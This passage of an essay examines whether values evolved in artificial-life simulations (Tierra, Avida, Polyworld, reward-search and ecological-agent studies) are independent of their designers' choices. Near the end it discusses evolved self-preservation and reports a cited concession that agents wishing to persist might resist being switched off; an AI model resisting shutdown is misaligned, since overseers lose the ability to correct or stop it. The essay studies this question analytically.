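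The organisms reached EQU by routes that nobody would have planned. The 23 successful lineages in the first row took between 51 and 721 mutational steps. In one of them, the mutation just before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first organism with EQU, it lost the EQU function.

However, the researchers had chosen the goal. If they had not rewarded EQU, 20 of the 23 mutations that completed it would have harmed the organism on balance.

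Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by studying a complex ability that could grow out of useful simpler ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. Their reply answers the biological question well, but it also shows how much the outcome depended on the people who wrote the list of rewards. EQU is an ability, not a value, but a designer could reward sharing energy or attacking neighbours in the same way.

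### Tierra: no score, but rules for time and death

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, built Tierra without any such list. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he argued that most simulated evolution could never be as creative as nature, because the simulator itself copied whichever organisms met the programmer's criteria. Organisms that copied themselves, he wrote, would be free to "invent their own fitness functions".

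Tierra's organisms live in a block of computer memory, the "soup", which holds 60,000 instructions. Each run starts with one ancestor of 80 instructions. Random errors alter the organisms' code, and two parts of the operating system affect their chances:

- *The slicer* gives each organism in turn some time on the processor. Organisms need this time to copy themselves.
- *The reaper* starts killing organisms when the soup is about 80% full. Newborns join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper takes whichever organism is at the top. An organism moves up when it executes an instruction that causes an error, and can move down when it succeeds at either of two difficult instructions.

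From this start, the organisms evolved a surprisingly rich ecology, and Ray had written none of its relationships into the program. Parasites 45 instructions long appeared, which had lost the code for copying themselves and ran a neighbour's instead. Other organisms then evolved that captured the parasites' processor time and drove them extinct. Some of their descendants, which Ray called social, could reproduce only next to similar organisms. Eventually, cheaters 27 instructions long settled between the social organisms and exploited them.

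The slicer nevertheless contains a setting that affects which organisms spread. Let *L* be the length of an organism's program. The slicer gives it time proportional to *Lᵖ*, where *p* is a number that Ray called the slicer power. Copying takes time roughly proportional to *L*, because the organism has to copy every instruction. If *k* and *c* are constants, the organism reproduces at the rate

*r*(*L*) = *kLᵖ* / (*cL*) = (*k*/*c*) *L*^(*p* − 1)

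When we compare two lengths, the constants cancel. A program of 40 instructions therefore reproduces (40/80)^(*p* − 1) = 2^(1 − *p*) times as fast as one of 80:

| Slicer power *p* | Time for the short program, relative to the long one | Reproduction rate of the short program, relative to the long one | Favoured length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 | Short |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Neither |
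| 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.71 | Long |

These differences are large. If the short program's advantage at *p* = 0.5 gives it 41% more copies per generation, it will grow from 1% of the population to more than half within 14 generations.

The result agrees with Ray's description of the rule. He wrote that a power below one favours small organisms, a power of one is neutral, and a power above one favours large organisms. He also wrote that slices of constant size favour small organisms. This is the case *p* = 0, where the short program reproduces twice as fast.

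Ray's runs mostly fit the rule too. Small parasites multiplied when selection favored small size. When it favored large size, organisms usually grew to the upper hundreds of instructions, and in one run they passed 23,000.

In the long runs under the neutral setting, the dominant organisms stayed 80 to 89 instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within only one or two million more, organisms of roughly 400 to 800 instructions took over. The slicer did not favour length in these runs, so something else must have favoured the longer organisms.

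The simple formula leaves out several things that could matter. Organisms differ in *c*, the number of steps they need for each instruction copied. The ancestor needs 839 steps to copy its 80 instructions the first time, so its *c* is about 10.5. An organism of 89 instructions that needed about 40% more steps than normal quickly lost to one of 79. Organisms also differ in expected lifespan, *T*, which depends on the reaper. The expected number of copies over a lifetime is proportional to *L*^(*p* − 1) *T*/*c*. Parasites also need a host nearby. When hosts become scarce, the parasites' calls for copying code fail, the errors move them up the queue, and the reaper removes them.

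The neutral setting favoured no particular length, but it unexpectedly rewarded organisms for overstating their length. Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994) describes a long run at this setting in which an organism of 36 instructions evolved with a declared size of 72. It received the processor time due to an organism of 72 instructions but had only 36 to copy. By the formula, this doubles its rate of reproduction, and the mutation spread through the soup.

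### Why every survival rule defines a fitness

This holds beyond Tierra. Let *D* stand for the rules of a world and *x* for the mix of organisms in it at some moment. Every type of organism *g* then leaves some average number of copies, *w*(*g*, *x*; *D*), over the next period, whether or not anybody writes that number down. Giving every type the same *w* would also be a design choice. A designer who wanted to avoid favouring any type could do this by choosing by lottery which organisms reproduce and which die, and the population would then change only by chance.

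Nelson and colleagues took a similar view of artificial life, writing that its measures of survival, such as the ability to gather food or energy icons, are "essentially objective functions". They wanted robots to drop out of the population only when they physically stop working, but calculated that evolving 50 robots for 100 generations, with half failing each generation, would wreck 2,500 robots. Even with an unlimited supply, people would choose the terrain and, because these robots cannot copy themselves, which survivors' designs to build next. Newer simulated worlds without rewards also need rules for energy, birth and death, and a designer who selects for novelty instead of success still decides which agents reproduce.

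Ray's claim that organisms invent their own fitness functions has a sound basis, because *w* depends on *x* as well as on *D*. Once parasites are common, resistance to them becomes useful, and Ray saw resistant organisms of 79 instructions dominate the soup for long periods without his changing any rule. Implicit fitness adapted in a way that no fixed written score could have, which is a real advantage.

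But the rules also determine how *w* responds to the other organisms. Tierra lets an organism read and run its neighbours' code but not overwrite it. If Ray had also blocked running it, the 45-instruction parasite could not have reproduced, and the organisms that exploited parasites would have had nothing to exploit. Ray acknowledged that the operating system and the instruction set determine which interactions are possible. He told the University of Delaware's *Messenger* that nothing else was predefined except "the physics and chemistry of the universe they live in". That exception is large, because it includes the slicer, the reaper and the permission to run other organisms' code.

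The slicer power, a single exponent in the scheduling rule, even affects how much parasitism and cooperation help Tierra's organisms reproduce. Dispositions to exploit or depend on others are the closest these organisms come to having values. Ray thought that social behaviour evolved because it allowed organisms to be smaller, with 61 instructions instead of 80. If *c* is the same for both sizes, this reduction makes copying 31% faster at *p* = 0 but no faster at *p* = 1. The parasite's reduction to 45 instructions makes copying 78% faster at *p* = 0 and again no faster at *p* = 1. Both ways of life should therefore be less common at *p* = 1, the neutral setting, unless they have other advantages. Ray's detailed ecological experiments all used selection for small size, so they don't test this.

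### Whether a survival rule expresses what its author wants

A defender of evolved values can accept that every survival rule defines a fitness criterion and still argue that the rule need not reflect what its author wants. Tierra supports this argument well. Ray needed a slicer because many organisms had to share one processor, and a reaper because the soup would otherwise have filled up and the run would have stopped.

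The results also surprised Ray. In Kelly's book, he recalls guessing that evolution might shorten his ancestor program from 80 instructions to about 75. After letting the program run overnight, he found an organism of 22 instructions that could copy itself without help from other organisms. In his paper, Ray quoted the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that devices with evolving criteria would not be useful for our purposes, because their criteria might diverge from ours.

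A survival rule can influence what evolves without reflecting a designer's preference, as the slow growth of the plants did in the earlier example. But a practical need rarely determines every detail of a rule, so the reply is weaker than it seems.

A full memory means some organisms have to die, but it doesn't determine which ones. In Avida, where space is also limited, an organism dies when a neighbour's offspring happens to land in its cell. Ray's reaper tends to kill the organisms that make the most errors, so that, in his words, "vigorous algorithms have a greater longevity". This part of the rule reflects a judgement about which programs ought to last, although on grounds of sound computing rather than morality.

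Designers can also adjust their rules after seeing what they produce. Ray's stated aim was for diversity and complexity to grow as they did in the Cambrian explosion, when many new groups of animals appeared within a relatively short time. For his longest runs, he used the neutral slicer power, which allowed large organisms to evolve if size turned out to be useful. This setting suited his aim, even though he had no particular organism in mind. If a designer finds that a setting fills the world with parasites and keeps it for that reason, the setting reflects the designer's preference, even if it was first chosen to save processor time.

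Ray's choice of slicer power is better evidence of what he wanted than his use of a reaper. He needed some kind of reaper whatever his aims, because the soup has room for only 60,000 instructions. If he had wanted only the shortest possible programs, he would have had good reason to set the slicer power below one for his long runs.

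## Evolved drives that differ from the fitness criterion

A world's rules determine which agents reproduce, but the agents don't necessarily want what the rules select for. Humans are the usual example. Natural selection favoured people who left many copies of their genes, yet hardly anyone wants gene copies as such. People want sugar, status and company, and many use contraception. A designer who writes a survival rule may likewise get agents that pursue something that isn't in the rule.

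Evolved values are most independent of the designer's choices when they are proxy drives, which differ from the fitness criterion. Nobody specifies a proxy drive, the designer often does not foresee it, and it may differ from anything the designer wanted. It can still depend on the design, because selection spreads a drive only where it helps agents reproduce, and the designer built the environment in which they do so.

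### Why agents seek proxies

An agent can learn only from what it senses, and it cannot sense its own fitness. The paper *Learning and evolution* points out that selection uses one number for each individual, its count of offspring, while the senses provide information throughout life that shows only very indirectly how well the individual is doing. Evolution may address this problem by turning some sensations into internal reinforcement signals.

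Suppose a simulated creature lives for 10,000 steps and has three offspring. It can learn almost nothing from three births about which of its 10,000 actions helped. If it inherits a signal that fires whenever it tastes something sweet, it gets feedback on every bite and can quickly learn where to find food. It then seeks sweetness and has offspring as a result.

Heylighen uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selectors" for such signals, because they stand in for natural selection, leading an animal to reject a bad action before it proves fatal. They can be wrong, as when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet. Natural selection removes lineages whose signals are systematically wrong, and over time it adds new signals to the old ones. For example, an animal first withdraws from a thorn that hurts, and its descendants learn to avoid the bush on sight. In Heylighen's account, the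 human wish for wealth, power and status also evolved this way, from an instinct for dominance that social animals developed through competition for scarce resources. None of these signals measures fitness as a whole, so they often conflict, as when a hungry person overeats and remembers their diet only afterwards.

### How a proxy depends on the world

Let a sweet plant give a creature 4 units of energy if it is nourishing and cost it 6 if it is poisonous, and let *q* be the share of sweet plants that are poisonous. The average gain from eating one is

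4(1 − *q*) − 6*q* = 4 − 10*q*

which is positive as long as *q* is below 0.4. If creatures reproduce when they have enough energy and can also eat other things, a taste for sweetness will spread at *q* = 0.2, where each sweet plant brings 2 units on average. At *q* = 0.5 each one costs a unit, and an aversion to sweetness will spread instead. Neither population wants offspring, so both drives differ from the fitness criterion. Yet the designer can replace one with the other by changing a single number.

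The theorist George Price gave the general rule in 1970. Let *z* be the strength of a drive in an individual and *w* the number of copies it leaves. If offspring inherit the drive unchanged, its average strength in the population changes in one generation by

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

where *w̄* is the average number of copies. The drive can be for anything at all, provided that individuals with more of it leave more copies. This is why evolved drives can be so unlike reproduction. But the covariance depends on the world's rules, and a drive that spreads under one set of rules can die out under another.

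A proxy can also outlast the conditions that favoured it. A craving for sugar helped people when sugar was scarce and harms many of them now that it is plentiful. Although the craving no longer serves reproduction well, it is still a product of selection under the diet of earlier generations. Similarly, agents that evolved in one simulated world and then moved to another would keep drives suited to the first. Their values would fit the second world's fitness criterion poorly, but would still reflect the choices of the first world's designer.

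### Searching for the best internal reward

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated agents with inherited drives. The agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, trees for shelter, walls and carnivores. Each agent inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network rated the agent's present situation and stayed fixed for life. The action network chose what to do, and learned during the agent's life to favor actions that led to better evaluations. Evolution therefore shaped what the agents liked. Ackley and Littman did not write a score for either network, but they chose what the agents could sense, which limited what the evaluation network could respond to.

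Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the relation between fitness and reward into a formal problem. Let *A* be a learning agent, *R* a set of possible reward functions for it, and *P* a probability distribution over a set of environments. Placing the agent with reward *r* in an environment *E* produces a history *h*, the record of everything it does and undergoes in its lifetime. A fitness function *F* assigns each history a number. The optimal reward is

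*r\** = arg max over *r* in *R* of 𝔼[*F*(*h*)], with *E* drawn from *P* and *h* from the life of *A* in *E* under *r*

The best internal reward, *r\**, is the one that produces the highest average fitness after the agent has learned from it. This reward does not have to resemble the fitness function *F*.

In their first experiment, it did not. An agent lived for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating made it not hungry for one step and added one point of fitness. Drinking added nothing. However, a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink it had a one in ten chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. Singh and his co-authors tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best was this one:

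| Agent's state | Fitness per step | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the first two rows matter most for how it valued water. They show a penalty of 0.04 for thirst, although fitness did not measure thirst. Every reward function that beat the best one based on eating alone penalized thirst, and only a narrow range of penalties worked. If the penalty was too large, the agent avoided thirst but ate too seldom.

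A second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food was hidden in two boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening one. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made a hungry agent prefer having a box half open, so it practised opening boxes while they were still empty and was ready when food arrived.

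A dislike of thirst and a liking for opening boxes are proxy drives that the experimenters did not write by hand. But the experimenters chose the four things that determine *r\**: the fitness function, the environments, the learning agent and the list of candidate rewards. The dislike of thirst raises fitness only because a thirsty agent cannot eat in these environments. If one drink lasted a lifetime, the penalty for thirst would be useful only until the agent first drank. Its usefulness also depends on how the agent learns. With enough time, a good learner rewarded only for eating would discover that it has to drink first, and would need no separate aversion to thirst.

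Singh and colleagues also found their rewards by testing every candidate on the list, without an evolving population. Their results show which drives would serve an agent best, but evolution may produce worse ones.

More recent work does use evolution, though often over a smaller set of options. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026) gave agents three motives besides the reward for finishing a task: causing any change in the world, visiting unfamiliar states, and being close to the goal. Evolution set the strength of each motive at five points during training, so a schedule consisted of 15 numbers. A schedule's fitness was the task score of an agent trained with it. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba had modelled the motives on early infancy, later infancy and adolescence, but the evolved schedules did not follow that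 order, and novelty was the strongest motive early on in both tasks.

On a task with a key and a locked door, the best evolved schedule raised the average score from 0.668 to 0.744. On a second task, evolution achieved little. The best schedules were already in the initial random population, and two of the four evolutionary methods chose schedules that scored zero in seven of ten repetitions. The early dominance of novelty surprised the author, but the author had included novelty as an option, and its strength depended on success at a task the author had set.

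### Rewards that change while the population lives

Bailey wanted to avoid setting permanent objectives. In his simulated ecosystem, creatures called Ents graze on plants, mate by touching and die of starvation, injury or old age. Each Ent learns from a reward with seven components:

*R* = *fθ*(food) + *bθ*(offspring) + *pθ*(pain) + Σ Δ*Cⱼθⱼ*

Here *f* is the amount of food eaten, *b* is the number of offspring produced, *p* is the pain felt, and Δ*Cⱼ* is the change in the Ent's stock of each of four "currencies", one of which is coins. The coefficients *θ* determine how much each component matters.

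Offspring inherit their coefficients from their mother, along with a record of how much reward of each kind an Ent can expect by a given age. For example, if the mother has collected more coin reward than expected by the time she gives birth, she passes on a slightly higher coefficient for coins and a higher expectation. If she has collected less, she passes on lower ones. Each mother thus shifts her young towards her own way of life, and mothers with many young have the most influence. The coefficient for pain is the only one that never changes.

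Coins are useless in this world, but Bailey started the Ents with a strong liking for them, a coefficient of 0.3, the same as for food. He then increased the supply. In preliminary tests with fixed behaviour, populations coped with 30 coins every ten seconds, but 50 or more always killed them, because the Ents spent their time collecting coins when they should have been eating and mating. In the main experiment the supply began at 10 and passed 100 after 10,000 seconds. Bailey compared populations that could learn, evolve their bodies or update their rewards:

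| What could change | Survived a fast increase | Survived a slower increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Bodies | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour and bodies | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour and rewards | 10 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| All three | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

Learning alone only postponed the collapse, because it made the Ents better at getting what they already wanted. Where the rewards could change, the coefficient for coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04 in the surviving populations, which had largely abandoned a value their designer initially gave them. But when bodies evolved too, every population died under the fast increase, probably because harmful variation in the bodies took effect before the rewards could adjust.

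Bailey next changed what coins did. When they worked as vitamins, adding energy and making reproduction more likely, the coefficient for coins rose to its maximum of 1.0 in all 12 populations. The coefficient for food fell from 0.3 to 0.13 with strong vitamins and to 0.04 with weak ones. When coins were a weak poison, their coefficient fell to 0.01 in the nine of 12 populations that survived. A stronger poison whose supply increased faster killed all 12 populations.

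He also trained Ents that had never seen a coin and began with a coefficient of only 0.001. The coefficient stayed near zero when he introduced useless coins and rose to 1.0 when he introduced vitamins. Across these two starting points, the final coefficient depended almost completely on what he had made coins do, and very little on whether he had started the Ents out liking coins or indifferent to them.

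Bailey also chose the seven components, found by trial and error starting coefficients that kept a population alive, fixed pain at −1 and capped the coefficients at 1. He acknowledged that the components are somewhat arbitrary and that the Ents can revise only those they have. Although an Ent can stop caring about coins, it cannot start caring about fairness because no component measures it.

### Rewarding gene copies directly

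If evolved values escape because drives differ from fitness, an agent that wanted fitness itself should be the least free of all. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, built such agents. At each step, an agent's reward is

*rᵢ* = Σ *k*(*gᵢ*, *gⱼ*)

where the sum runs over all living agents *j*, including the agent itself, and *k* is the share of genes that *i* and *j* have in common. An agent with 32 genes that lives alongside one relative with 16 of the same genes, and nobody else related to it, receives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. On dying, it also receives the discounted sum of all the copies of its genes that will exist afterwards. No animal could learn from such a signal, because no organ counts gene copies in other bodies. The authors describe the reward as "given by God", and so possible only in a simulation.

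The agents moved about a grid, gathered food, fought and reproduced. In the simpler of two worlds, they reproduced without mates, making exact genetic copies of themselves. Their behaviour passed through four phases. First, they learned to survive and attacked everyone they met. Second, they gathered enough food to reproduce, and violence within families rose. Third, they began to recognise and spare their relatives. Fourth, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them.

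The reward explains even this last habit. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, an extra relative with the same genes, in a family that maintains its size forever, is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An infertile agent's own remaining *m* steps are worth 10(1 − 0.9*ᵐ*), which is always less than 10, so it gains by dying whenever its death permanently adds one member to the family. Death could do that in this world because a killer took half of its victim's food.

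Abrantes and colleagues wrote no rule about sparing relatives or feeding the young, yet both behaviours served a value they had specified exactly. Surprising behaviour is therefore weak evidence that agents have escaped their designer's values. The designers also decided that agents become infertile with age and that an agent that kills another inherits its food. Without those two rules, an old agent would have had much less reason to let its family kill it for its food.

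### Whether survival gives an agent values of its own

A defender of evolved values can accept all this and look for the agent's independence in its need to stay alive. Heylighen traces values to the need of living things to keep rebuilding themselves, and stresses that this takes a constant supply of energy and materials. Even a single cell has a membrane that admits nutrients and keeps toxins out. A river also depends on a supply, but unlike a thirsty animal, it does not seek more water when it dries up.

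Heylighen argues that present AI is like the river in this respect. A program stops when the power fails, and the data centre's staff are the ones who keep the power on. He therefore holds that AI has no inherent values, only "acquired preferences" that come from its users, its developers and the text it learned from. In his view, putting AI in a robot would not give it inherent values, because a robot's hard parts are insensitive to most changes around them and its only regular need is electricity. An organism's hormones, cells and tissues, by contrast, respond to the slightest disturbance in the conditions that keep it alive.

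Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, propose building agents that have something to lose. The paper offers a theoretical framework and no experiment of its own. The agents would meet two conditions. First, an agent's sensors, motors and decision-making would be parts of its world, so that events there could damage them. Second, the agent would drift towards states from which it could never recover unless it acted to prevent this. Most simulations reset an agent after it dies, but these agents' deaths would be permanent.

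Such an agent does best, in their view, by keeping its options open. They measure this by *empowerment*, the amount of influence that an agent's actions have on what happens next. In standard notation it is

max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S′*)

where *I* is the information that the agent's actions *A* carry about the later state *S′*, and *p*(*a*) is the way it chooses among them. If eight actions lead reliably to eight different states, empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the agent is dead, every action leads to the same state and empowerment is zero. Since other agents can widen or narrow one's options, an agent that looks far enough ahead has a reason to protect those it depends on. It may even come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself, and so care for them.

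Heylighen starts from the same point but draws nearly the opposite lesson. He thinks selection for survival breeds selfishness and a drive for dominance, and he is reassured that AI has not undergone it. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that agents with a wish to persist might resist being switched off, but they consider powerful agents with no stake in the world potentially more dangerous. Their argument for care requires agents to depend on each other strongly enough, and in a simulation the designer sets the strength of that dependence.

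In an experiment that they cite in their own support, two agents each had to keep their internal state in balance to survive. The agents began to help only when their partner's need was part of their own drive, not when they could merely observe it. In the simplest version of this drive, an agent tries to reduce *d* + *cd′*, where *d* is its own distance from a healthy state, *d′* is its partner's, and *c* is the weight it gives to its partner's distance. Giving away food that raises *d* by 1 and lowers *d′* by 3 reduces the total only if *c* is greater than one third. If *c* is zero, the agent has no immediate reason to give. The need to survive made both agents value their own balance, but the experimenters had to connect that value to the other's welfare.

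They also cite a simulation that looks more favourable, in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom so that a pet could move about more. The agent got no reward for helping, but it sought the greatest variety of future actions and states, including the pet's states.

### Designed needs and designed deaths

Designers choose an artificial agent's needs and the ways it can die. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that experimenters often decide arbitrarily which states count as terminal, and they list many ways to make a simulated agent vulnerable, each of which gives it different problems to avoid. Damage can blur its vision, low energy can weaken its motors, its memory can lose entries at random, and computation can produce heat that slows it down.

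A designer can also express a preference by choosing what an agent needs to survive. Suppose an agent regains energy only when a user rates its work highly, and the program deletes it when its energy reaches zero. Over many generations, agents that seek approval will replace those that do not. Approval will matter to them as food matters to an animal. The designer wanted this result, and the survival rule produces it just as an explicit reward for pleasing people would.

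Heylighen could fairly answer that an energy counter is not self-maintenance, since this agent neither makes nor repairs its parts. A program that did both would test his theory better, but somebody would still have written its artificial chemistry. Physical machines are a harder case for the critic, because no designer chose the laws of thermodynamics, and any machine that lasts needs energy and repairs. But the designer still chooses where the energy and repairs come from, and a robot that runs on sunlight has very different reasons to care about people than one that needs a person to plug it in.

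As with an animal's hunger, none of this shows that such needs belong to anyone but the agent. By Heylighen's standard, if a machine really maintained itself, even the values its designer had planned would be its own. The reply therefore refutes only the inference that an agent's values are independent of its designer's choices because they are its own, and not the claim that they are its own.

Some form of self-preservation would be common across designs, though what agents avoid would vary. If agents can act to avoid death, and those that survive longer leave more copies, selection will usually favour avoiding whatever kills them, whether cold, hunger or a bad rating. This drive is very different from benevolence, and even it has exceptions. In Abrantes and colleagues' simulation, old agents stopped defending themselves once their deaths could feed their families.

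## Designing the world: resources, bodies and physics

Besides deciding what agents need and how they die, a designer chooses how food grows, what agents can see, which actions they can take and what happens when two of them meet. The argument for evolved values depends on its third premise, that building a world is not choosing values. If that premise were true in the sense the argument needs, changing the world's settings would leave the agents' values much the same. Researchers have tested this, partly by accident, by changing one setting at a time and observing what evolved.

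### A world without rewards

Joseph Bejjani, Aaron Walsman and their colleagues ran the largest of these tests for *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, published in October 2025. Their agents have no reward and do not learn during their lives, so behaviour changes only through mutation and selection. The biggest runs had more than 60,000 agents at a time on a grid of 1,024 × 1,024 cells. Each agent needs three resources:

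- *Water.* Every action uses a little. The spent water returns to the landscape and flows downhill.
- *Energy.* Every action uses some of this too, and it is then gone. New energy grows slowly on biomass that lies in the open.
- *Biomass.* This is the material of the agents' bodies, and the total never changes. An agent must collect a surplus before it can produce a child, and when it dies, its biomass stays where it fell.

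An agent that runs short of a resource quickly loses health, and at zero health it dies. Ageing does a little more damage with every step, so no agent lives forever. An attack kills every agent in the 3 × 3 square in front of the attacker, which can then eat what the victims were carrying.

All agents sense their own condition and the resources in their cell. The researchers can add a compass, which gives an agent its heading, and vision, which shows it a patch of 7 × 7 cells. They can also switch the attack action on or off. A small neural network without memory turns what the agent senses into one action at a time.

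Bejjani and colleagues used several resources to make the problem slightly harder than finding one kind of food. That choice has no obvious bearing on how agents should treat each other. Their world is therefore a fair test of the premise, since nobody designed it to produce killers or pacifists.

### Sensors, terrain and foraging

One of their worlds is a beach, with water on one side and dry land on the other. At first, agents multiply in the water. Some wander onto land, cannot find their way back and die there. Their biomass stays on land, so the water slowly loses the material that new agents need. In one run without compasses on a 256 × 256 grid, the last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

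With a compass, some lineages evolved the habit of walking inland, eating and returning to the water. The researchers counted this long-distance foraging as present when the free biomass on land fell at least 10% below its peak. They ran each version four times, for up to two million steps:

| Grid width | With compass: foraged inland | With compass: died out | No compass: foraged inland | No compass: died out |
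|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

In a larger set of 192 runs, populations with a compass discovered this foraging at about 35 times the rate of those without one. Widening the grid from 128 to 512 cells raised the discovery rate about sixfold.

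The shape of the land also affected whether agents foraged inland. On the 512 grid, agents with compasses did so in all four runs on an island and all four on an isthmus, but in only three of four beside a channel and two of four around a lake. The researchers suggest that an agent on an island or isthmus can always reach water by walking east or west, while no such simple rule works around a lake or beside a channel.

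These results mostly concern skills. Agents live on the same biomass and water whether or not they have a compass, and the compass makes them better at getting both. But skills also affect which dispositions spread. A tendency to walk inland usually killed agents that could not find their way back but benefited those that could. A designer who adds a sensor can therefore change whether selection favours seeking a place or avoiding it.

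The tests of resource rules also provide more evidence about agents' skills than about their values. Bejjani and colleagues changed how fast biomass produces energy and how many cells contain biomass at the start. Foraging remained reliable when they cut energy production to about a thirtieth of its usual rate. When more cells started with biomass, foraging became more reliable, extinction became rarer, and the average peak population rose from 1,608 (biomass in one cell in 16) to 5,353 (one cell in two). The agents in these tests lived on the beach and could not attack, so the results cannot show whether scarcity makes agents more violent.

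### How often agents attack

Attacks bear more directly on values. In a world covered by water, the researchers compared agents that had vision and a compass with "blind" agents that had only a compass. The averages from four runs of each kind were:

| Grid width | Share of actions that were attacks: sighted | Share of actions that were attacks: blind | Kills per attack: sighted | Kills per attack: blind |
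|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.5% | 6.5% | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 512 | 1.5% | 4.5% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 256 | 1.4% | 2.1% | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 128 | 1.1% | 14.8% | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The 14.8% average is misleading because one blind population, which was dying out, spent 56% of its actions on attacks. The other three averaged 1.1%, the same as the sighted agents. The researchers describe the sighted agents' kill rate as about 75%, but this isn't necessarily the share of attacks that killed, because one attack can kill several agents. Two of the blind populations averaged slightly more than one kill per attack.

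On the 512 grid, sighted agents attacked a third as often as blind ones but killed twice as many per attack. Multiplying the two averages gives roughly 11 kills per 1,000 actions for sighted agents and 17 for blind ones. The higher rate does not prove that blind agents were more disposed to kill. They could not see whether anyone was in front of them, and may have struck often because most blows hit nothing. A better measure of aggression would be how often an agent attacks when another is within reach.

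Crowding complicates the comparison further. Blind agents sometimes gathered in dense clusters, where almost any blow would hit someone, but sighted agents almost never did. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that sighted agents may have adapted to avoid each other. If so, vision led to a lasting disposition to keep away from others, which counts as a value.

Their test of attack strength gives clearer evidence. An agent has at most 10 points of health, and the standard attack removes all 10. On the 256 grid, the researchers also tried attacks that removed 5 and 2.5 points. When they halved the damage, sighted agents attacked much less often, populations grew, and agents spent more time moving and eating. Halving it again made little further difference.

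Weaker blows kill fewer agents per attack even if nothing evolves. The drop in the number of attacks is different, because an agent can attack as often as before whatever the damage. The researchers' explanation is that attacking became less useful, so selection favoured it less. A simplified calculation shows how quickly the benefit can fall. Suppose a healthy victim needs *n* blows, each blow lands with probability 0.75, and the attacker gets nothing unless all of them land. If it always strikes *n* times, it kills 0.75*ⁿ*/*n* victims per blow:

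- At full strength, *n* = 1 and the attacker kills 0.75 victims per blow.
- At half strength, *n* = 2 and it kills 0.28.
- At quarter strength, *n* = 4 and it kills 0.08.

The first halving costs the attacker more than the second, which fits the results.

Even a setting that seems to concern only growth affected aggression. When the researchers lowered the health of newborn agents from 5 points to 1 and halved the speed at which agents heal, agents attacked less often, although kills per attack hardly changed. The standard attack already killed any agent in one blow, so the drop in attacks cannot be due to a change in how easily victims died. The researchers think agents attacked less because those born weak had to spend their early lives feeding.

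These two tests are strong evidence against the premise, if it means that building a world has no effect on values. Nobody rewarded peace or violence, but changing one number in the rules for fighting affected how often agents attacked. Each test covered only four runs per setting on one size of grid, so the results show that such effects exist but can't tell us how large they would be elsewhere.

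A designer can also remove a behaviour. The agents on the beach never attacked each other because the attack action was off. This doesn't show that they were peaceful, because selection could neither favour nor weed out a tendency to harm others when no agent could act on it. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) describes the same limit in Echo, John Holland's simulation of adaptive agents. Echo's agents could evolve new combinations of fighting, defence, trade and mating, but no actions beyond those the designer had defined.

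### Polyworld and the price of a child

An energy rule had already led to cannibalism in a simulation from the early 1990s. Larry Yaeger, then at Apple, built Polyworld, a flat world in which evolving neural networks control organisms that see, eat, mate, fight and die. When an organism dies, its body becomes food. *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes a type of population that Yaeger called the "indolent cannibals". They stayed close to their parents and offspring, and mated with, fought, killed and ate one another.

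These cannibal populations were most common in early versions, where newborns' energy didn't come from their parents. Killing and eating a newborn that carried *e* units of energy could therefore bring in up to *e* units that no parent had supplied. Yaeger then made parents supply this energy. Eating the child could now return at most the *e* units they had given it, and they also lost whatever energy they spent on mating and fighting. After this change, the cannibals appeared only occasionally, near the corners of the world.

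When Yaeger removed the food that dead organisms leave behind, similar populations still evolved. He concluded that the main advantage of staying together was that mates were always nearby, not the food. The free energy made a crowded, violent life possible, but an observer who inferred from these organisms' diet that they had a taste for their own kind would have misread what selection was favouring.

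The edges of the world also shaped behaviour. In an early world without edges, where an organism that left on one side came back on the other, a population evolved to run straight ahead at full speed and constantly try to eat and mate. In worlds with walls, organisms often ran round and round the edge, where they met mates and found the bodies of earlier runners. When Yaeger made the edges deadly, a population evolved to keep turning rapidly, which kept the organisms away from the edges but let them cover enough ground to find food and each other.

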